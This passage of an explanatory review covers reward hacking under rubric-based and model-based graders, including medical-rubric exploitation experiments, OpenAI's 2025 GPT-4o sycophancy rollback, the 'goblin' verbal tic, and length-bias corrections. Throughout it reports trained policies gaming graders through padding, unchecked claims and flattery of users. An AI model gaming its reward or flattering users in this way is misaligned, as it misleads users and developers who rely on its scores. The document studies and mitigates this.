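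*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by how far the training judge's scores diverge from the gold judge's. It acknowledges that the gold judge isn't ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide such a gap. That holds if the bias adds the same amount to every score throughout training. But gpt-oss-120b's error grew as the Llama policy learned its trick, because the policy rarely or never used it at first. Both judges' scores rose together, so measuring the gap would have missed the hacking.

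The same doubt applies to other experiments that use gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Zhang and colleagues also graded their trained policies with it, so the small gains from ratings could partly reflect its preferences.

Human graders don't fully solve the problem. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry" in which human evaluators perceived a gain of 9.4 points after a model was trained on human preferences, while measured correctness fell by 1.8.

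Researchers don't need a gold judge when a program can check the outcome. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports experiments in which a program checks whether agents that operate a computer completed their tasks. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate given by one judge, CUAJudge, rose 25.0 percentage points more than the pass rate given by the program. The difference was only 4.2 points for SeekJudge and 2.9 for a third judge, OS-Themis. But OS-Themis was much stricter than the program throughout, and the pass rate it gave rose by only 7.9 points, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that training with a judge improved the policy much.

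## How training exploits rubrics

A confident tone or a tidy layout can sway a judge that gives one overall score. Rubrics were meant to reduce this bias by replacing the overall impression with separate checks. For example, if a criterion covers only whether an answer names a cause of inflation, bold text should not affect the mark. Developers can also see from the marks why an answer scored as it did.

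Early results from training on rubrics were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' answers. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

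A smaller experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

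Much of the improvement came from the reference answers, which raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gains there may come from exploiting its mistakes. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because those questions have known answers.

### How extra text raises the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and a rubric of six criteria with these weights is used to score two answers, one two sentences long and the other several pages.

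| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests offering fluids often | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
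| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **0.74** |

The long answer gets the higher reward although it leaves out the most important advice. If it mentioned urgent care in its last paragraph, it would score 1, even if a worried parent would struggle to find the advice there. If it also recommended an ice bath, the reward would stay the same because no criterion covers ice baths.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured these incentives by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the previous two edits were no larger than noise.

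### When the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet

A policy can exploit a rubric when the judge misapplies a criterion, or when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measures these two kinds of exploitation separately.

To measure judge error, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical prompts and another on science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% of both.

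Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Over all the test prompts, the exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it ignores criteria on which the panel splits.

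| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after real improvement had stopped. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the same policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

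Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

- In 36%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, a criterion might ask for a cause of inflation and an explanation of how it raises prices, and the judge would accept the cause alone.
- In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

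GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge reduces the problem without removing it. Some of the errors attributed to gpt-oss-120b may be the panel's, because in a separate test gpt-oss-120b matched the labels of medical and science experts about as well as the panel models did.

The panel is expensive to run, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's reward in every run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, but nothing in the training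 reward indicated that training should stop. The check can't reveal anything the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with answers written for the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves out what went wrong

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, and compared it with the original model. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model on 78.4%. After excluding ties, this reversal occurred on 304 of 432 prompts. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

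| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because most criteria reward the presence of content. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims are true or that something unwanted is absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer could go wrong.

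During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The comparison without the rubric put long answers at some disadvantage. The judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims. An answer three times as long will tend to contain more false claims even if the same proportion are false. As the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not rise.

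The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers trained each policy once, and their evidence about presence-based criteria is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal using a different method. It trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies on medical rubrics and scored them on physician-written criteria that the training hadn't used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

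That study also had two judges compare answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained policy in writing. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 1.2%. Because the judges can disagree this much, one judge's verdict without a rubric is weak evidence that a rubric has failed.

### Negative criteria and criteria that must hold together

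The obvious way to discourage unwanted content is to add criteria that penalize it. *Rubric Dropout* describes RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of such criteria for known failures. Mahmoud and colleagues left a controlled test of targeted negative criteria to future work.

In a weighted sum, other criteria can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose the fever rubric gains a seventh criterion, "Contains no irrelevant advice", with a weight of 0.9. Only the short answer meets it. The long answer's reward falls from 0.74 to 0.60, but the short answer's rises only to 0.58. A heavier penalty would put the short answer ahead, but a fixed list of criteria can't cover failures that its writers didn't foresee.

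*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead proposes grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the original fever rubric, the criteria on urgent care and aspirin could form a safety group, and the other four could form a home-care group. The short answer would still score 0.49, while the long one would lose its credit for avoiding aspirin and drop to 0.51. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that removes the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3.

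Training with this method, called ProRubric, raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, with no loss on the ordinary rubric. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 29.5 to 45.8. The smaller policy still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the gap to a trade-off, because the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the other requirements. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, as the long answer's narrow lead in the example shows.

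The study tested other explanations for the drop. Cutting the answers' length by 42% didn't restore the score on the physicians' criteria, and a stronger KL penalty restored it only once the policy had stopped learning. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of it, which fits the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this kind of scoring worked best.

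### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random subset of them at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem well organized, earns a reward only some of the time. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge marks the full rubric in one call anyway, so dropout requires no extra calls.

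Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria shrinks every answer's expected lead by the same factor. It also adds noise with a variance of roughly

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's mark on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group's average. Suppose two answers are both 3 points ahead, one because of a single criterion and the other because of three criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria dropped, the variances are 2.25 and 0.75. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal from the answer that depends on one criterion. The researchers treat this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

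Qwen3 policies were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored them on medical and science benchmarks whose rubrics differed from those used in training. The table gives the gold judge's scores, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and domain | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Peak, about half dropped | Late, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
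| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Dropout barely changed the peak and mainly slowed the decline after it, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain much less from dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

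Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped had a late score of 26.2, but a repeat scored 23.1, no better than training on the full rubric. The 8B science policy's 7-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single run.

Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways. If three criteria ask for a clear structure, dropping each one independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. Neither form of dropout can penalize an error that no criterion mentions.

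### Repairing and revising rubrics

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find omissions in a rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The new version must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review of whether it keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

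Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. In one test, the repairs lengthened the rubrics only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing out the bad answers.

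Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 28.9% to 33.6%, while the best competing method reached 32.4%. The evidence that it reduces reward hacking is indirect. It comes from final scores corrected for length or style, not from tracking exploitation during training. The method takes many model calls per rubric, and if the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, that mistake can end up in the revised criteria. A policy may also find exploits that the attacking model never tried.

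Developers can also revise the rubric as the policy changes. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a system whose criteria changed during training from vague requests for mathematical accuracy to specific facts, such as the correct answer and how to derive it. Specific criteria should be harder to satisfy with a vague answer, but the change in wording doesn't show that policies exploited the rubric less.

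Revising a rubric also brings a risk, because the policy's answers shape the criteria that will later score it. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops in which the criteria drift from their original meaning. To detect this, they propose periodically having the current judge score a fixed set of answers and checking how well its scores on each criterion correlate with the original scores. They haven't yet tested the method. A low correlation could also mean that the judge has improved, so a person would need to check which scores were right.

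## Two reward biases that reached ChatGPT

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Developers rarely explain how a reward changed a model in public use, but OpenAI has done so for two unwanted behaviors in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year later it explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. Both explanations come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check them against the training data or the reward scores.

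### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI tests many small post-training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The reinforcement-learning stage uses several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals affect how the model behaves.

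The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and data freshness. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the policy writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The scores below are invented.

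| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary reward ranks the candid one higher. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real weights, what its primary signal was, or how it turned users' ratings into scores for new answers. Scoring new answers probably required a reward model trained on past ratings.

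In public datasets, people favour agreement only slightly on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a newer dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, but in Chatbot Arena the gap reached 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

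#### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward was also based on thumbs ratings, so if those ratings favoured flattery, the A/B test would have counted an increase in flattery as an improvement. The test had the same weakness as a gold judge that shares the training judge's bias.

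Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company also had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

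Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that HH felt off, and that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language.

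Three employees also said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing didn't flag the problem, unless the discussion took place outside the formal review. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it before release.

#### Rollback and repair

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

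OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account from that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of the company's model training, whereas the longer account presents the thumbs reward as new in this update. Both could be true if earlier updates used the ratings differently, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

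The restored version may also have been sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March. They say GG was among the updates chief executive Sam Altman meant when he said recent ones had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If GG was already sycophantic, the changes made in April can't fully explain the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much each change contributed. Neither account gives figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update.

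After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try models early and give direct feedback
- publish known limitations with smaller updates
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback

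OpenAI later changed the reward as well. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

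The system card doesn't specify whether the grader that supplied the reward also measured the improvement. If it did, some of the improvement could come from answers that exploit the grader's blind spots. User preferences also continued to conflict with this training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

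### The goblins

The second habit was mostly harmless, and OpenAI took several months to trace it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar with them, so the company investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

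Many of the mentions were metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes answers users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins." OpenAI gives percentage increases but no absolute rate, so the word may still have been rare. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt's request for playful language could explain some of that difference, but not why mentions of goblins became more common from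 one model to the next.

#### Comparing rewards for the same task

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Comparing answers to the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result.

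OpenAI doesn't give a formula for the comparison, but a natural one is

$$U = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big( \bar r_t^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_t^{\,\text{without}} \big)$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks in a dataset that have both kinds of answer, and the two terms in brackets are the average rewards with and without the words. Suppose that on one task the answers with a creature average 0.7 and the others 0.5, and that on a second task the averages are 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are +0.2 and −0.1, so the uplift for the two tasks together is +0.05.

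The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave the creature answers higher average scores in 76.2% of the datasets. Like a win rate, this percentage doesn't show how large the effect was. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, they would score higher in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. A false alarm is more likely than that if Codex checked many reward signals.

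The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the style around it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, so a reward for playfulness would favour them even if the word itself didn't affect the score. A counterfactual test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word and rescore the answer, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The company later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, which suggests that the reward favoured a whole style of metaphor.

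OpenAI also doesn't disclose how it built the Nerdy grader. Mother Jones describes the reward as coming from human evaluators' rankings, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether people, a reward model or an LLM judge supplied the scores. To avoid the same mistake, a developer would need to know the source of the scores, the grader's instructions and the weight of its score in the total reward.

#### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

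The Nerdy reward applied only when the policy had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without that prompt, and found that the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 4% to 12%, a rate of 0.1% without it would have risen to about 0.3%. A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely with one prompt can make it more likely with others.

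OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. But we would also expect parallel growth if some other part of training had encouraged goblins everywhere. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The company also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to do the same and starts reinforcement learning already mentioning them more often, which gives the reward more to reinforce. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It didn't measure how much of the spread came from this loop and how much from direct transfer.

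An independent experiment suggests that the loop could have mattered a lot. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that mentioned goblins. Every training example had the same system prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins with that prompt and with others.

| Prompt during training | Mentions with the same prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
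|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama) | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Persona prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Persona prompts, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit spread widely when researchers taught it with the generic prompt, but when they used a more distinctive persona, it appeared almost only under that persona. The exception was when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. In that case, it mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts before the persona training and 68.0% afterward.

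Zhao and colleagues trained one model from scratch with a persona that used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Its rate of goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others, so training on a nerdy persona didn't by itself cause much spread to other prompts in this experiment. In OpenAI's models, the habit may have spread another way, such as through fine-tuning data that contained goblins without the Nerdy prompt. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, not with a reward, and OpenAI's models are far larger and went through many stages of training, so the habit may have spread more directly from the Nerdy prompt to other prompts in those models.

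The researchers also reduced the habit's spread to other prompts. While training Qwen with the generic prompt, they added a KL penalty for changes in how the model answered without a system prompt. Mentions with the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%, while mentions with other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's reasoning model dropped. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would also remove good ones.

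These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the prompt had reduced the habit in GPT-5.4, but it returned in GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. Wired reported it on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. That explanation contains no results from a model trained entirely after OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, so it doesn't establish whether those repairs were enough.

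## Removing a bias from the grader, and what can take its place

OpenAI could delete the reward signal that favoured goblins because its only purpose was to encourage a personality that the company had retired. Most biased graders give scores that also reflect quality, so a developer has to remove the bias and keep the rest. Developers have tried changing the pairs that the grader learns from, changing the grader's structure, and correcting its scores afterwards. Most of these methods target length bias. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 papers on removing such biases, argue that a correction can pass its own check while training shifts to exploiting a different bias.

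### Changing the training pairs

The simplest remedy is to balance the data so that longer answers win and lose equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this on their three datasets, and Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results as follows.

| Dataset | Correlation of score with length, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | −8.9 points |
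| Stack Exchange | 0.55 | −0.09 | −8.1 points |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | −6.9 points |

A grader that ignores length should lose some accuracy if the test pairs still favour longer answers, because it can't use length to predict which answer is preferred. But the balanced WebGPT model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Policies trained against the balanced models won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO policies on Stack Exchange and 44% on RLCD.

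Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on WebGPT in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the resulting policy was still worse. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons and the other answers in 45%. The policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the balanced grader seems to have pushed it towards answers that were too short.

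Counterfactual pairs are more targeted. He et al. start with a pair of answers that people have ranked, keep the better one unchanged, and rewrite the worse one to include a trait that raises the reward model's score, such as polished jargon in a wrong explanation of inflation. After checking that the unchanged answer is still better, they fine-tune the reward model on the new pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They report that this reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved general accuracy. Because the trait is always added to the losing answer, the reward model could learn to penalize it even where it is appropriate.

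Other methods construct the pairs differently. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt and automatically loses, so a long, tidy answer to the wrong question counts as bad. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this raised a policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the reward model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used counterfactual pairs to raise the same kind of win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. They tested the reward model itself only on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a model that penalized length far too heavily would have passed.

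### Separating length from quality inside the model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, and trains their sum to predict which answer people prefer:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y)$$

An extra loss term pushes $r_L$ to correlate with length and $r_Q$ not to. After training, the developer discards $r_L$ and uses $r_Q$ as the reward. In the original experiments, the correlation between $r_Q$ and length fell almost to zero with little loss of accuracy. Policies trained on $r_Q$ also scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

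Later tests were less favourable. In Bu and colleagues' version, ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN's policy and 19.0% for the ordinary policy. Kim and colleagues' ODIN policy was also worse than the model it started from, so Lamparth and colleagues caution that the run may have failed.

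Discarding $r_L$ also discards any legitimate reason to prefer a longer answer. Bu and colleagues found that both length balancing and two-headed models more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Their own method keeps the length head but gives it a weight that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

A request for a detailed guide can then have a larger $w$ than a request for a definition. In a single run, the resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter.

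Instead of adding a second head, Shen and colleagues trained a small model alongside the main reward model to learn the length bias, then removed the small model before PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting policy's answers 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and the answers were shorter in all six configurations. This is some of the better evidence for any of these methods because people did the judging.

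Causal regularization is based on the idea that a score shouldn't change if only an irrelevant trait changes. Developers can rarely observe the same answer at two lengths, so Wang and colleagues (2025) train a causal reward model with a penalty for differences between the distributions of its internal representations of, say, short and long answers. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this kind of invariance requires matching distributions, but matching distributions don't guarantee it. If longer answers are better on average, the penalty also removes some information about quality. One version of the method reduced bias and improved accuracy on sentiment tasks after PPO. Another lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, although some of the baselines were below 50%, so those runs may have failed for other reasons.

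### Subtracting length from the score

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and correct its output. A length penalty charges every answer a fixed rate:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the answer's length. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts, and the developer charges 0.4 points per 100 words.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
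|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is inflation? | Clear definition | 80 | 1.3 | 0.98 |
| What is inflation? | The same definition, padded | 280 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Explain three causes of inflation | Explains one cause | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Explain three causes of inflation | Explains all three | 400 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

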